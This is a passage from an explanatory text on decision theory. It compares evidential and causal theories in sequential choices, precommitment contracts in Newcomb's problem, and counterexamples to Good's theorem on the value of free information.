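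### Evidential theory and plans

Eve is still expelled if she follows evidential decision theory. Meacham supposes that her choice about one piece is no evidence of her choices about the others, so she maximizes V by taking every piece. But an agent who maximizes V avoids the losses in the cases with predictors. She refuses both of the seller's offers and keeps whichever box she first asked for. In Psycho Insurance she doesn't press the button and takes the bet, which gains her $0.50 if the forecast is right.

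In Newcomb Insurance with a perfect predictor, she values the four plans, in the order of the original table, at 125, 75, 25 and −25. She therefore plans to take one box and bet on the predictor, and each step of this plan also has the highest V when she reaches it. Taking both boxes and betting against him would have paid $50 more whichever forecast he had made. She can accept this because she never held that causally better sequences are always preferable, so Ahmed's case is a problem only for people who hold that view.

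But she doesn't always follow her own best plan. Rothfus (2018), in *Evidence, Causality, and Sequential Choice*, uses an example of Skyrms's to argue that evidentialists do little better than causalists on dynamic consistency. *Evidence, causality, and sequential choice* (2024) argues more broadly that, on the assumptions behind the charge of inconsistency, every decision theory that satisfies two attractive postulates has the same problem.

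Weatherson (2024), in *Why Ain’t Evidentialists Rich?*, gives an example with numbers. The agent sees how a fair coin lands and says "Up" or "Down". A demon who has not seen the coin then guesses the result. He has reliably predicted what she would say after heads and after tails, and he guesses at random if her answer tells him nothing or surprises him. Her payoffs are:

| | Demon guesses right | Demon guesses wrong |
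|---|---|---|
| Heads, says Up | 40 | 400 |
| Heads, says Down | 0 | 0 |
| Tails, says Up | 28 | 40 |
| Tails, says Down | 44 | 0 |

After heads, everyone says "Up". After tails, an evidentialist says "Down" because she expects 44 from that answer and an average of only 34 from "Up". The demon will have foreseen her answer after tails, and he guesses correctly if it is "Down" but at random if it is "Up". Her answers reveal how the coin landed, so she averages (40 + 44)/2 = 42. An agent who follows Gallow's version of causal decision theory says "Up" after tails as well, so the demon always guesses at random and the agent averages (40 + 400 + 28 + 40)/4 = 127.

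If the evidentialist could choose a plan before the toss, the plan with the highest V would be to say "Up" in both cases. She abandons that plan only after seeing tails, so the case falls outside Schwarz's principles, which apply only when no news arrives between choices. Weatherson also shows that the comparison of earnings depends on the size of a prize available only after heads, when both theories recommend the same choice. If that prize were less than 60 instead of 400, the evidentialist would earn more on average.

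## Committing before the prediction and looking before the choice

Weatherson's evidentialist abandons her best plan only after she sees how the coin lands. Something similar can happen in Newcomb's problem if the agent may look inside the opaque box before choosing. A causalist has a different difficulty if she can bind herself before the predictor predicts her choice. She will pay a great deal to make herself take one box, even though she considers that the wrong choice.

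### A contract before the prediction

Everitt, Leike and Hutter (2018), in *Sequential Extensions of Causal and Evidential Decision Theory*, describe an agent who can pay $300,000 before the prediction to sign a contract that makes her pay $2,000 if she later takes both boxes. Once she signs, two-boxing yields $1,000 less than one-boxing whatever the opaque box contains, so she will take one box and the predictor will foresee it. Signing therefore leaves her with $700,000.

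If she doesn't sign, the result depends on what she does later. Let q be her credence that she would take one box without the contract. With a 99% accurate predictor, not signing is worth

990,000q + 11,000(1 − q) = 11,000 + 979,000q.

V and U both give this figure because the forecast and the choice of boxes are still to come, and both formulas treat them as possible results of not signing. The two theories still lead to different decisions. An agent who is sure she will maximize V later has a q of 1, so she values not signing at $990,000 and refuses the contract. One who is sure she will maximize U has a q of 0, values not signing at $11,000, and signs. She would have paid up to $989,000 to do so. An evidentialist who doubts she will follow her own theory should also sign if q is below about 0.70.

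Everitt and colleagues put the causal value of not signing at 501,000, because the agent in their model starts with a credence of 0.5 that the opaque box is full. She signs whichever figure is used. After the prediction, the contract would be worthless to her, because it would cost her $300,000 and give her a reason to leave the $1,000 behind without changing what is in the opaque box.

*Functional Decision Theory* (2017) treats this willingness to pay as an argument against causal decision theory, because the correct theory should endorse its own use. It reports that some causalists, including Joyce, accept the inconsistency over time as rational. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a causalist defence that distinguishes two kinds of evaluation. The first takes the agent's circumstances as given, and by that standard two-boxing is rational. The second also counts earlier mistakes,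 such as failing to prepare for the predictor. A two-boxer made such a mistake if they turned down a cheap contract, but not if they never had the chance to sign one.

### A look inside the opaque box

Now suppose there is no contract, but the agent may look inside the opaque box for free after the prediction. Skyrms's *The Value of Knowledge* describes a version in which the predictor is just as accurate about people who receive this offer.

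Once she knows what the box contains, she can learn nothing more about it from her choice, as *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) also notes. Taking both boxes then maximizes both V and U, whatever she has seen.

An agent who maximizes V can foresee that if she looks, she will take both boxes, and people who take both nearly always find the opaque box empty. Looking therefore has a V of 11,000, while taking one box without looking has a V of 990,000. She would pay up to $979,000 to avoid seeing what is in the opaque box, even though looking could not change its contents. An agent who maximizes U will take both boxes either way, so she is indifferent about looking.

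The evidentialist refuses to look only because she expects to follow V afterwards, as her own standard of rationality requires. If r is her credence that she would take just the opaque box whatever she saw, looking has a V of 11,000 + 979,000r. When r is 1, looking is as good as not looking.

In a related case from Ian Wells (2019), an agent can pay to commit herself before a second choice. An evidentialist pays, because she knows that she will otherwise make a choice that is bad from her present standpoint according to every plausible theory. A causalist keeps her money, unless she expects to become an evidentialist in the meantime. Ahmed replied that the comparison is unfair because the two agents have different evidence about what they will do. Weatherson answers that this is also true in Newcomb's problem, where two-boxers expect an empty box and one-boxers expect a full one. If Ahmed's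 complaint is sound, evidentialists can't appeal to the wealth of one-boxers either.

### Good's theorem

The evidentialist's refusal to look conflicts with the statistician I. J. Good's 1967 theorem that free information never lowers the expected utility of a choice. Information is free if getting it takes no money or time, closes off no opportunity, and doesn't change what any option would be worth in any state.

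Neth's *Rational Aversion to Information* illustrates the theorem with a race between two horses, A and B. A bet on either horse wins $1 or loses $2. The agent thinks the horses are equally likely to win, so each bet is worth −$0.50 and she should not bet. Before choosing, she can listen to an accurate weather forecast. Rain and sunshine are equally likely, and A has a 3/4 chance of winning in the rain, while B has a 3/4 chance in the sun. After either forecast, a bet on the favoured horse is worth 0.75 · 1 − 0.25 · 2 = $0.25. Listening first is therefore worth $0.25, compared with $0 for choosing without listening.

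For the general proof, let the Es be the possible answers to a question, of which exactly one is true. Let EU(A | E) be the expected utility of option A calculated with the agent's credences conditional on E. If A* is the best option before she knows the answer, then

EU(choose now) = Σ Cr(E) · EU(A* | E)

EU(look first) = Σ Cr(E) · max EU(A | E),

where "max" picks out the highest value among all the options, given that answer. A* is one of those options, so for every E the maximum is at least EU(A* | E). Each term in the second sum is therefore at least as large as the matching term in the first. Looking is strictly better if some answer that the agent considers possible would make another option better than A*.

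Savage proved a form of this result in 1954, before Good did, and Skyrms reports that two manuscript pages by Ramsey contain a version from the 1920s.

### An agent who may misuse the answer

The proof assumes rational future choice where it takes the maximum. Skyrms points out that the agent must be certain both that she will update her credences correctly and that she will then choose the best option. His example of someone who fails the second condition is a "compulsive loser", who learns the answer and then picks the worst act available. An agent without this certainty should replace the maximum with an average over what she might do:

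EU(look first) = Σ Cr(E) · [Σ Cr(A | E & look) · EU(A | E)].

Suppose that a correct guess wins 10, a wrong guess loses 10 and abstaining is worth 0. The agent thinks the two possible answers are equally likely, so guessing is also worth 0. If she can look up the answer and is sure to use it properly, looking is worth 10. If she expects to guess wrongly with probability 0.6 even after looking, looking is worth 0.4 · 10 − 0.6 · 10 = −2, and she should abstain without looking. The kind of mistake also matters, because if she would instead abstain with probability 0.6 after looking, looking is worth 0.4 · 10 = 4.

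The probability of a mistake may depend on a hidden trait, as it did for the professor. Suppose careful people guess wrongly 10% of the time after looking, and careless people 90% of the time. If the agent's credence that she is careful is 0.375, her probability of a mistake is the same 0.6. But if careful people are more inclined to look, her credence that she is careful might be 0.75 conditional on looking, which makes her conditional probability of a mistake 0.3. Looking then has a V of 4 and a U of −2. Without the assumption of rational future choice, refusing free information can maximize U even when accepting it maximizes V.

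A much smaller doubt can be enough. At the racetrack, a bet on the wrong horse after the forecast is worth 0.25 · 1 − 0.75 · 2 = −$1.25. If the agent's credence that she would bet on the wrong horse is w, listening is worth 0.25 − 1.5w, so she should refuse to listen if w is above 1/6. Neth argues that even rational people should allow for mistakes in updating, because whether someone will update correctly is an empirical matter and nobody can rule out, for example, having a stroke. An agent may therefore have reason to avoid information even if she in fact always updates correctly.

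*Functional Decision Theory* describes information as a tool that an agent can disregard if she expects it to be false. But disregarding it is a later choice, and she may not trust herself to make it. Skyrms gives the example of Ulysses, who expects the sirens' song to convince him that the rocks are harmless but doesn't now think that believing this would make them any safer. Since he can't count on ignoring the song, he has reason to avoid hearing it.

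### When looking is itself a sign

The evidentialist may refuse to look in the opaque box even when she is certain that she will update and choose correctly, so her case shows a different limit of Good's theorem. Good's proof relies on Savage's fixed weights for the states, and Skyrms credits Adams and Rosenkrantz (1980) with showing that the theorem fails in Jeffrey's theory. Skyrms argues that the theorem holds for his K-expectation, as long as the information affects neither the utilities nor the chance of each result given the act and K.

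Patrick Maher found in 1990 that causal decision theory can also recommend refusing free information, if looking is evidence about the states. *The Value of Evidence and Ratificationism* (Dziurosz-Serafinowicz 2023) gives a simplified version of Maher's case. Professor Finkelstein has put one coin in a black box and another in a white box. The agent can bet that the coin in the black box is heads up, winning 50 cents if it is and losing $1 if it isn't. Before betting, she may look in the white box. Finkelstein has predicted whether she will look, and turned the black box's coin heads up if he predicted she would.

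Suppose Finkelstein is right 80% of the time and the coin in the white box reveals nothing. After looking, the agent would be 80% sure of heads. The bet would then be worth 0.8 · 50 − 0.2 · 100 = 20 cents, so she would take it. But if her present credence in heads is 0.5, U is calculated with this credence, because looking doesn't turn the coin over. This gives looking a value of 0.5 · 50 − 0.5 · 100 = −25 cents. She won't bet if she doesn't look, so she should refuse to look. Looking would do no harm if she could rely on herself not to bet afterwards.

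Dziurosz-Serafinowicz proposes ratifiability as a remedy and proves that looking at free evidence is always ratifiable, because Good's argument still works when all the credences are conditional on looking. In the example, someone who has decided to look assigns a value of 20 cents to looking and 0 to not looking. But refusing is also ratifiable here, since someone who has decided against looking is 80% sure of tails. Ratifiability therefore permits her to look but doesn't require it.

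Dziurosz-Serafinowicz also gives figures on which refusing is not ratifiable, but treats refusing as no evidence about the coin. If looking is evidence, refusing must be too, because the credences conditional on each must average out to the agent's present credence. In the example, the present credence is 0.5, the credence conditional on looking is 0.6, and the agent is equally likely to look or refuse, so the credence conditional on refusing must be 0.4. Refusing is ratifiable with that value.

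Another case, from *Counterexamples to Good's Theorem*, depends on how causal decision theory values future choices. A psychologist has put $1 in whichever of two boxes she thinks the agent would take without further evidence. A friend offers the agent a note saying which box is full, and the note is 90% likely to be right. If the agent doesn't read the note, she expects to pick the full box and get $1. If she reads it, she will follow it and get 90 cents on average, so she should refuse to read it. Good's formula doesn't give this result because it values choosing without the note at the U of the better box, which is only 50 cents if she has no idea which one is full. The same gap between present and future acts caused the problem in Two Rooms.

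According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Nielsen showed in 2024 that only causal decision theory respects the value of information. If so, the result favours U over V, but it must be restricted in some way that excludes cases like Maher's. Dziurosz-Serafinowicz says that causal decision theory always respects the value of information when looking is not itself evidence about the states. Looking inside the opaque box meets that condition if the predictor forecast only the choice of boxes and the agent will take both either way.

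Skyrms also applies the theorem to deliberation, which can produce free evidence about what the agent will do. He argues that a causalist should normally use this evidence, but that the theorem doesn't justify always waiting for more. If there were always more to learn, the agent would never act. In the Shell Game, someone torn between B and C might deliberate forever. If failing to decide leaves her with nothing, she would do better to pick one at once. The theorem doesn't apply because it assumes that she will make the best choice after deliberating, and here she may not choose at all.

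### Inexact observations and caution

Good's proof also assumes that exactly one of the possible answers is true. Ahmed and Salow give an example in *Don't Look Now* where this fails. A clock has no markings and one hand, which can point to any of 60 positions, numbered 0 to 59. A glance rules out every position except the true one and its two neighbours. The agent can buy a bet that the number is odd or a bet that it is even. Each costs 60 cents and pays $1 if it wins. Before she looks, each bet is worth 50 cents, so she should buy neither.

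If the hand is at 52, a glance leaves 51, 52 and 53 as possibilities. Two of these are odd, so the agent becomes two-thirds confident that the number is odd and buys the losing bet. The same happens at every position, so looking is certain to cost her 60 cents. She can't correct for this by reasoning that the true position is the middle one, because she can't tell which three positions remain. The possible answers overlap, since "51, 52 or 53" and "52, 53 or 54" are both true if the hand is at 52.

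A critic could object that people always know what their evidence is. Ahmed and Salow reply that this is at least disputed, so the theorem isn't the platitude it seems to be.

Their other counterexample concerns an agent who is cautious in a way that ordinary expected utility theory forbids. A lottery draws a number from 1 to 100, and she faces two separate choices:

| | 1 | 2–11 | 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
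| First choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $0 |
| First choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $0 |
| Second choice, safer | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Second choice, riskier | $0 | $5 million | $1 million |

Most people prefer the riskier option in the first choice and the safer one in the second. If they learned that the number was 11 or lower, the two choices would become identical, so they would have to change at least one of these preferences. If they learned that it was higher, their choice would make no difference to the outcome. So in at least one of the choices, the information could lead them to an option they now consider worse, but not to one they now consider better. People who accept Buchak's theory may think it rational to refuse the information for this reason, while others count this refusal against the theory.

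Ahmed and Salow replace Good's advice with a principle they call Conditionality. Under this principle, a rational agent will make her act depend on the true answer to a question whenever she can do so freely. This can't be worse than choosing now, because she may arrange to do the same thing whatever the answer is. Learning the answer is only one way to make her act depend on it. The agent who expects to guess wrongly after looking could instead have a computer look up the answer and enter the correct guess. That would be worth 10 to her, while looking for herself is worth −2.

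### Conditioning on the next act or on a whole policy

Everitt and colleagues extend V and U to any number of choices. They are interested in artificial agents whose environment contains information about them, such as a copy of their source code. In their model, the agent alternates between acting and observing, and hidden facts s may influence both her acts and what she observes. A policy π specifies an act for every possible history. If h is the history so far and a is the next act under π, the value of continuing with the policy is

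W(h) = Σ Cr(e | …) · [u(e) + W(h, a, e)],

where the sum runs over the possible next observations e. There are three ways to complete the credence:

- The action-evidential version uses Cr(e | h & a), which treats only the next act as evidence.
- The policy-evidential version uses Cr(e | h & a & later acts follow π), which treats the planned later acts as evidence too.
- The causal version uses Cr(e | h & do(a)), which treats the next act as an intervention.

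A causal version that intervened on the whole policy would give the same values as one that intervened on the next act. An intervention removes the arrows that lead into an act, so planning to intervene later reveals nothing about s, and later acts can't cause earlier observations. In symbols,

Cr(e | h & do(π)) = Σ Cr(s | h) · Cr(e | s & h & a) = Cr(e | h & do(a)),

where the sum runs over the hidden facts. The later observations drop out because their probabilities add up to 1.

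All three versions assume that the agent will choose rationally in the future, since they allow only policies that pick the highest-valued act after every history. But the model must give each act a positive probability, because otherwise the agent couldn't condition on it. She therefore treats her acts as uncertain when she uses them as evidence, but as certain when she plans.

In the contract case, both evidential versions recommend taking one box without signing, and the causal version recommends signing and then taking one box. For the look inside the opaque box, Everitt and colleagues calculate these values with a 99% accurate predictor and an initial credence of 0.5 that the box is full:

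| Policy | Action-evidential | Policy-evidential | Causal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Look, take one box | 500,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Look, take both | 501,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |
| Don't look, take one box | 990,000 | 990,000 | 500,000 |
| Don't look, take both | 11,000 | 11,000 | 501,000 |

Looking and then taking one box ties for the highest policy-evidential value, because a plan to take one box is evidence of a full box. But the agent wouldn't carry out that plan, since after looking she would gain $1,000 by taking both. Both evidential versions therefore recommend taking one box without looking. The causal version recommends taking both boxes and ranks looking and not looking equally.

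The evidential versions still disagree about how bad it would be to look. Suppose the agent will see the contents unless she pays $600,000. Paying and then taking one box is worth 390,000 on either version. On the action-evidential version, looking and taking both is worth 501,000, so she should look. On the policy-evidential version, it is worth only 11,000, because her plan to take both boxes already counts as evidence that the opaque one is empty. She should therefore pay.

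The causal values depend on which facts the model includes in s. Everitt and colleagues show that if the model instead treats the same uncertainty as chance in the environment, leaving only one possible hidden state, the causal version gives the same values as the action-evidential one. They have no general rule for deciding what belongs in s and describe finding one as an open question.
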